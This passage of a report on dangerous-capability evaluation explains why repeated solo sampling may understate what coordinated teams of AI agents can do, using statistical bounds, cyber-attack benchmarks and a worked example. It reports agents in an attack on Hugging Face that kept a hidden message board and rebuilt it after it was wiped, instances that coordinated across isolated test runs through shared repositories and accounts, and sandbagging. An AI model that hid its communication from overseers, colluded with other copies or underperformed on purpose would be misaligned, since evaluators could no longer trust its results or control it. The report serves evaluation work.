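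The same risk applies when copies judge what to do. Understanding AI warns that large groups of agents may be prone to groupthink, and notes that the agents in the attack on Hugging Face called themselves a "collective" and sometimes made sacrifices for the shared goal. Copies that agree with one another have difficulty noticing when their goal is wrong.

### When speed becomes capability

A team that is faster but no better than a single agent can still achieve things that the agent can't, because many tasks have a deadline. Even without a deadline, early results can make later work better. Understanding AI gives the example of AI research. Agents that run experiments faster don't become more intelligent, but the next model may be better because of what they found.

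Adding agents can speed up research only so much, because some experiments take a fixed time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 40 go to training runs that can't be shortened and 60 to work that agents can share. With 100 agents and a λ of 0.6, the shared work shrinks from 60 days to about four. The whole project then takes 44 days, which is 2.3 times as fast. Even with unlimited agents, it could not go more than 2.5 times as fast. Similarly, Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold acceleration of AI research any time soon, but has not ruled out a threefold one.

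Security work often has a hard deadline. Suppose a software company announces a flaw and its customers install the fix within 24 hours, but a single agent needs 60 hours to turn the flaw into a working attack. If isolated agents all need about 60 hours, they will all fail no matter how many an attacker runs, and pass@k with a 24-hour limit will be zero. A team has to work 2.5 times as fast as a single agent to finish in time, which takes between four and seven agents within Ord's range for λ.

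## Using sampling results to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability

An inability argument that rests on repeated sampling usually runs like this:

1. The model failed all n of its attempts at a dangerous task.
2. So the chance p that one attempt succeeds is very small.
3. So even k copies, the most an attacker could run, would probably all fail.
4. So the model lacks the capability, at least in the hands of that attacker.

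To conclude from single attempts that k copies of a model would also fail, evaluators need far more failed attempts than they normally collect. Even then, this conclusion applies only to copies that don't share progress.

### What a failed attempt shows

A run can fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. The model may refuse, give up early, hit a bug in the test software, or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). These causes tend to affect every copy alike, so more attempts don't help. For example, a model missed the HotpotQA question described earlier 128 times until it had a better harness.

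Giving up early is easy to test for. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and counts how many of 16 milestones it reaches on the way to a full attack. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports running the test with and without a prompt to keep trying whenever the model stopped early. The prompt raised the average from 9.62 milestones to 10.14. Anthropic needed this comparison to learn that giving up early explained few of the missed milestones.

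The definition of success matters too. ExploitGym, another test in the system card, counts an attack only if it uses the flaw the model was given, although agents sometimes get in through a different one. That rule makes sense for measuring how well a model exploits a particular flaw, but an argument that the model can't carry out attacks should count attacks through any flaw.

### How little a run of failures rules out

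Suppose all n attempts fail. If p were above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This is the upper limit on p at 95% confidence, and for large n it is close to 3/n. After 300 failures, p could still be about 1%, and at that rate 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

Putting this limit into the formula for pass@k gives the highest chance of success that k isolated copies could still have:

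1 − 0.05^(k/n)

| Failed attempts | Highest p | Highest pass@100 | Highest pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% | about 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | about 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | about 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 584,000 | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 5% |

The upper bound on an attacker's chance of at least one success depends only on the ratio of the attacker's attempts, k, to the evaluator's failures, n. A hundred failures are compatible with a 95% chance that the next hundred attempts include a success. To keep that bound below 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker could make, or about 580,000 failures for an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts.

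Nobody will run 580,000 attempts at a long task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated attacks on computer networks, so that many attempts could use 58 trillion tokens.

If the evaluator and the attacker pay the same price per attempt, the evaluator has to spend 58 times as much as the attacker. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025) defines a non-state attacker, for its security rules, as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If such a group spent its whole budget on attempts at one task, an evaluator relying on sampling alone would have to spend about €58 million to rule out success.

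These limits are worst cases, and the most likely value of p after many failures is lower. If an evaluator initially considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after n failures, the chance that k more attempts include a success is k/(n + k + 1). That is about 50% when k equals n, and 97% for 10,000 more attempts after 300 failures. An evaluator with good reason to think the model can't do the task would get a much lower figure, but most of the reassurance would come from that reason and not from the 300 failures.

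Adding up failures across different tasks can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Claude Sonnet 5 produced no complete attack on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws with at least five trials each. Those 205 or more failures imply that its average success rate is at most about 1.5%. But five failures on one flaw are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% on that flaw, and an attacker may need to exploit only one.

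### Why the limit doesn't cover teams

The arithmetic assumes that no attempt affects another. In the made-up five-stage task described earlier, sharing each success raised 100 agents' chance of success from about 0.1% to at least 52%. No number of failed solo attempts can rule out this kind of gain, because agents on a team can build on each other's successes.

Wang and colleagues base their warning that single-agent tests may understate what teams can do on their Browser Exploit task, which comes from ExploitBench and uses a flaw that developers fixed in 2024. On the 16-point scale, solo agents averaged 3.75 with a standard deviation of 0.75, and teams of ten averaged 5.40 with a standard deviation of 0.92. An evaluator who had set the danger threshold at 7 would have seen about 100 solo agents fail and at least one of ten or so teams succeed.

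This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A hundred failures are compatible with a p of 3%, and at that rate there would be a 26% chance that at least one of ten isolated agents succeeds. If solo scores followed a normal distribution, the best of ten isolated agents would average about 4.9, only half a point below the average team. With so few teams, that gap could be due to chance. A score of 7 is also far short of a complete attack. The warning is reasonable, but its best support comes from tasks that aren't dangerous, such as the puzzle game that teams of five usually finished and solo agents never did.

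Evaluators may wrongly believe that attempts are separate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how instances of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across the AI Security Institute's test runs, and used accounts that other instances had created. In the OpenAI incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face, agents set up a hidden message board inside an internal software service. OpenAI unknowingly wiped the board, and the agents later rebuilt it.

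Contact of this kind makes both successes and failures harder to interpret. A success may be the work of several agents rather than one, and 300 linked failures are weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than 300 independent ones, because one agent's bad idea can mislead the others. An evaluator who wants isolated attempts has to find every place where one run could leave something for another to read.

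Anderson also argues that real attacks gain more from coordination than Anthropic's search for software flaws did. In that search, agents working separately could find flaws confined to one piece of code. In a real attack, many agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent may learn what to look for from another's discovery. OpenAI's agents used attack methods that others had posted, and Anderson thinks the agents might have failed without those methods. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has rerun the incident without the message board.

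What failed attempts show about a team of copies depends on why they failed. If every copy lacks the same knowledge or makes the same error of judgement, a team will probably fail too. If copies run out of context, or each solves a different part of the task, teamwork directly addresses the problem. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model can't stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and it bases this partly on specific weaknesses that the model shares with Claude Mythos 5.1. This type of argument can extend to teams, provided the evaluator shows that the weaknesses persist when copies check one another's work.

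### Why one success outweighs many failures

A single verified success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something. The result also applies to teams, because a team's members can each work alone. Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The best estimate of its success rate is 0.01% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker who made 30,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. If all 10,000 attempts had failed, the evaluator would know only that the success rate was probably below 0.03% for isolated copies with that harness, budget and time limit.

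The AI Security Institute's results in the Opus 5 system card show why a few successes are stronger evidence of a capability than a few failures are of its absence. Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No other model has completed it, but ten failures by another model would still be compatible with a success rate of 26%, not far below Mythos Preview's 30%. The institute rightly draws no strong conclusion from a handful of failures about whether Opus 5 could attack industrial systems by itself.

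A success is evidence this strong only if it is genuine. ExploitBench replays each attack with several random arrangements of the program's memory, so an agent can't pass by hard-coding an address that happened to work once. ExploitGym's check is weaker in one respect, because the same model that made the attempt also judges whether the attack used the intended flaw.

### When sampling makes a model look too dangerous

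Pass@k can also exaggerate a threat, because an attacker without a good verifier may be unable to tell a working method from the failures.

Failed attempts in the real world can also have serious consequences or be noticed. The AI Security Institute reports that Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in eight of ten attempts. The simulation recorded alerts but had no active defenders to respond to them. The agent also began with a foothold inside the network and a stated objective. The institute therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly protected networks that the attacker has already entered.

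Sometimes the attacker has fewer tries than the evaluator. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@100 of 99%, but someone with materials for only three physical experiments would have a 14% chance of success.

An evaluator can't assume that these exaggerations cancel out what sampling misses about teams. On a task with a perfect checker and unlimited retries, such as crashing a program on one's own computer, none of the exaggerations apply and the gains from teamwork may be large. On a task with three tries and no checker, the exaggerations could be large and the gains from teamwork small.

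### What evaluators and developers do now

Most published guidance asks evaluators not to underestimate models, but does not specify what that means for the number of attempts or for teams. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists full elicitation as a part of developers' policies. Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give, for example through better prompts and tools. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has the same aim.

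The EU Code is more specific. The European Commission explains that the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must be able to elicit a model's capabilities as well as the people likely to misuse it can. They must also give evaluators enough computing power for long runs, parallel execution and repeat runs. The Code lists parallelisation, interaction with other AI systems and collusion between them as possible sources of risk.

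The Code's appendix on evaluations sets no minimum number of attempts and doesn't explicitly require a test of communicating agents. Still, a company could hardly claim to have matched a capable attacker's methods if it had tested one agent at a time while free software let anyone run a team. The Code also tells companies to test a model with the tools and scaffolding that its users are likely to have, which arguably already means testing teams of agents if a product starts them.

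Another provision of the Code could leave gains from teamwork unmeasured. A company can skip parts of the full assessment if its new model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on light benchmarks. A model trained to cooperate might score the same as its predecessor when working alone but much higher in a team. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring that no known difference between the models could foreseeably raise the risk, so a company that had added teamwork training would have to consider whether that training could do so.

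In practice, developers make few attempts per task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, notes that Anthropic reported pass@5 for some of its weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran five trials for each flaw in ExploitBench and five for each of 50 types of crash in the Firefox browser. Of the 250 Firefox trials, 131 produced a full attack. Five trials per task are enough to show a capability when a model succeeds half the time, but if a model never succeeded, they would provide very little evidence that it lacks the capability.

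Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, which removes one cause of misleading failures. On ExploitBench, it raised the time limit from 5 to 12 hours but used the benchmark's own harness rather than a custom one designed to improve scores. The AI Security Institute says higher token limits would probably have improved the results of its own simulations.

Outside evaluators also have limited time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. METR called its evaluation preliminary and assessed whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, not whether it met any particular safety threshold.

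Most tests of agent teams are not tests of dangerous capabilities. The Opus 5 system card reports that a team of ten scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent, and that a team of five reached a score of 0.6 on ProgramBench 2.2 times as fast as one agent. The card's descriptions of its cyber tests don't mention teams. Anderson concludes that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do, and names only two exceptions in system cards, the Opus 5 tests and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena. The broader criticism holds, although Anderson overlooks similar tests in the Opus 4.8 system card.

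In the clearest published test of a team on a dangerous skill, Anthropic had 45 agents search for software flaws, and ran the test with both Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The test appeared in a study of how groups of agents behave, not in a system card. Anthropic therefore already has software for running teams and has used it for security work, so adding a few teams to ExploitBench would be a modest step.

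### Sampling as a first screen

Team tests cost too much to run on every task, and repeated sampling is a sensible way to choose which tasks warrant them. The example safety framework in METR (2025) includes trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations, and sampling fits the lighter kind.

If any isolated attempt genuinely succeeds, the argument that the model lacks the capability fails, and no team test is needed to refute it. If some attempts get most of the way, or different attempts complete different parts, a team test is urgent. Recording such attempts only as "not solved" would hide this progress. In the institute's Doing Life simulation, for example, Opus 5 never finished but once reached step 22 of 23, the furthest of any model.

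Sampling results are most reassuring when hundreds of varied attempts all fail to get past the first stage for a reason that all copies share. Even then, testing the copies as a team is worthwhile, though less urgent, because a single shared hint could get all of them past that stage.

Anthropic notes that deciding exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the company has already put the required safeguards in place. A limited budget for team tests is therefore best spent on models that a developer wants to release without such safeguards because it believes they lack the dangerous capability.

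### How to calibrate sampling against teams

An evaluator can check how far sampling results carry over to teams by running both on the same tasks.

1. **Set the terms in advance.** Choose the attacker's budget, the time limit, the number of tries and the verifier before seeing any results. Decide what chance of success would be too high.
2. **Record every stage.** For each run, log which stages it completed and when. If few runs reach a late stage, start extra runs from a saved state just before it.
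3. **Run both methods.** Collect a pool of solo attempts and at least ten small teams, with the same model, tools and time limit.
4. **Compare at equal cost.** Set a team of five against the best of five solo agents, or of more if the team used more tokens. Compare the means and the spreads, since both affect the best result.
5. **Follow the gains.** Where small teams do better, test larger ones, and also several small teams side by side. Where they don't, try at least one other team design before concluding that teamwork adds nothing.
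6. **Publish the conditions.** Report the verifier, budget, time limit, team design and number of team runs along with the scores.

A small set of team runs can show that sampling understates the danger, but it can't show that teams are safe. On Browser Exploit, the averages for teams and solo agents differed by 1.65 points, more than five times the standard error, so about ten teams were enough to show clearly that a team beats one agent. But if ten teams all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be 26%.

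### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its model can't break into a certain kind of network. The attack has five stages, and a test program can confirm each one. The developer assumes an attacker who can pay for 100 agent runs of 12 hours each and can practise on a private copy of the network, where failed attempts have no consequences. The developer decides to drop the argument if the attacker's chance of success is above 5%.

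The developer first runs 400 solo attempts, and all of them fail. That result alone is consistent with a success rate as high as 0.75%, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts up to a 53% chance of success. The developer then checks how far the runs got and finds that six of the 400, or 1.5%, completed four stages. It starts another 100 runs from a saved state after the fourth stage, and two of them finish. The estimated chance for a full solo attempt is therefore 1.5% × 2%, or 0.03%. This gives 100 isolated copies a 3% chance of success, which is just low enough for the argument to hold on the sampling evidence.

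Next, the developer runs 20 teams of five with a shared forum. No team finishes, but the teams get further.

| | One solo agent | Best of five solo agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least two stages | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Completed at least three | 15% | 56% | 80% |
| Completed at least four | 1.5% | 7% | 35% |
| Completed all five | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean stages completed | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
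| Standard deviation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The teams used 1.5 times as many tokens as five solo agents, so a fairer comparison is with the best of eight solo agents. The chance that at least one of the eight would complete four stages is about 11%, still well below the teams' 35%.

The developer can now forecast the attacker's chance of success. If each of five team members has a 2% chance of finishing the fourth and last stage, a team that reaches that stage has a 9.6% chance of finishing it. Multiplying by the 35% chance of reaching it gives 3.4% per team, or about a 50% chance that at least one of the 20 teams the attacker could afford will succeed. The forecast is crude, because a team that reaches the last stage late has less time left than the runs that started there. But it is far above the 5% limit, and the failure of 20 teams is consistent with it.

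Because the small teams showed a gain, the developer tests five teams of 20, and one of them completes the attack. Although all 400 full solo attempts failed, this one verified success means the developer has to treat the model as capable of the attack and rely on safeguards to prevent it. If all five large teams had failed too, the argument that the model lacks the capability would still have been unreliable, because five failures allow a chance of up to 95% that another five teams would include a success. The developer could then have claimed only that 100 isolated copies had about a 3% chance of success under the tested conditions.
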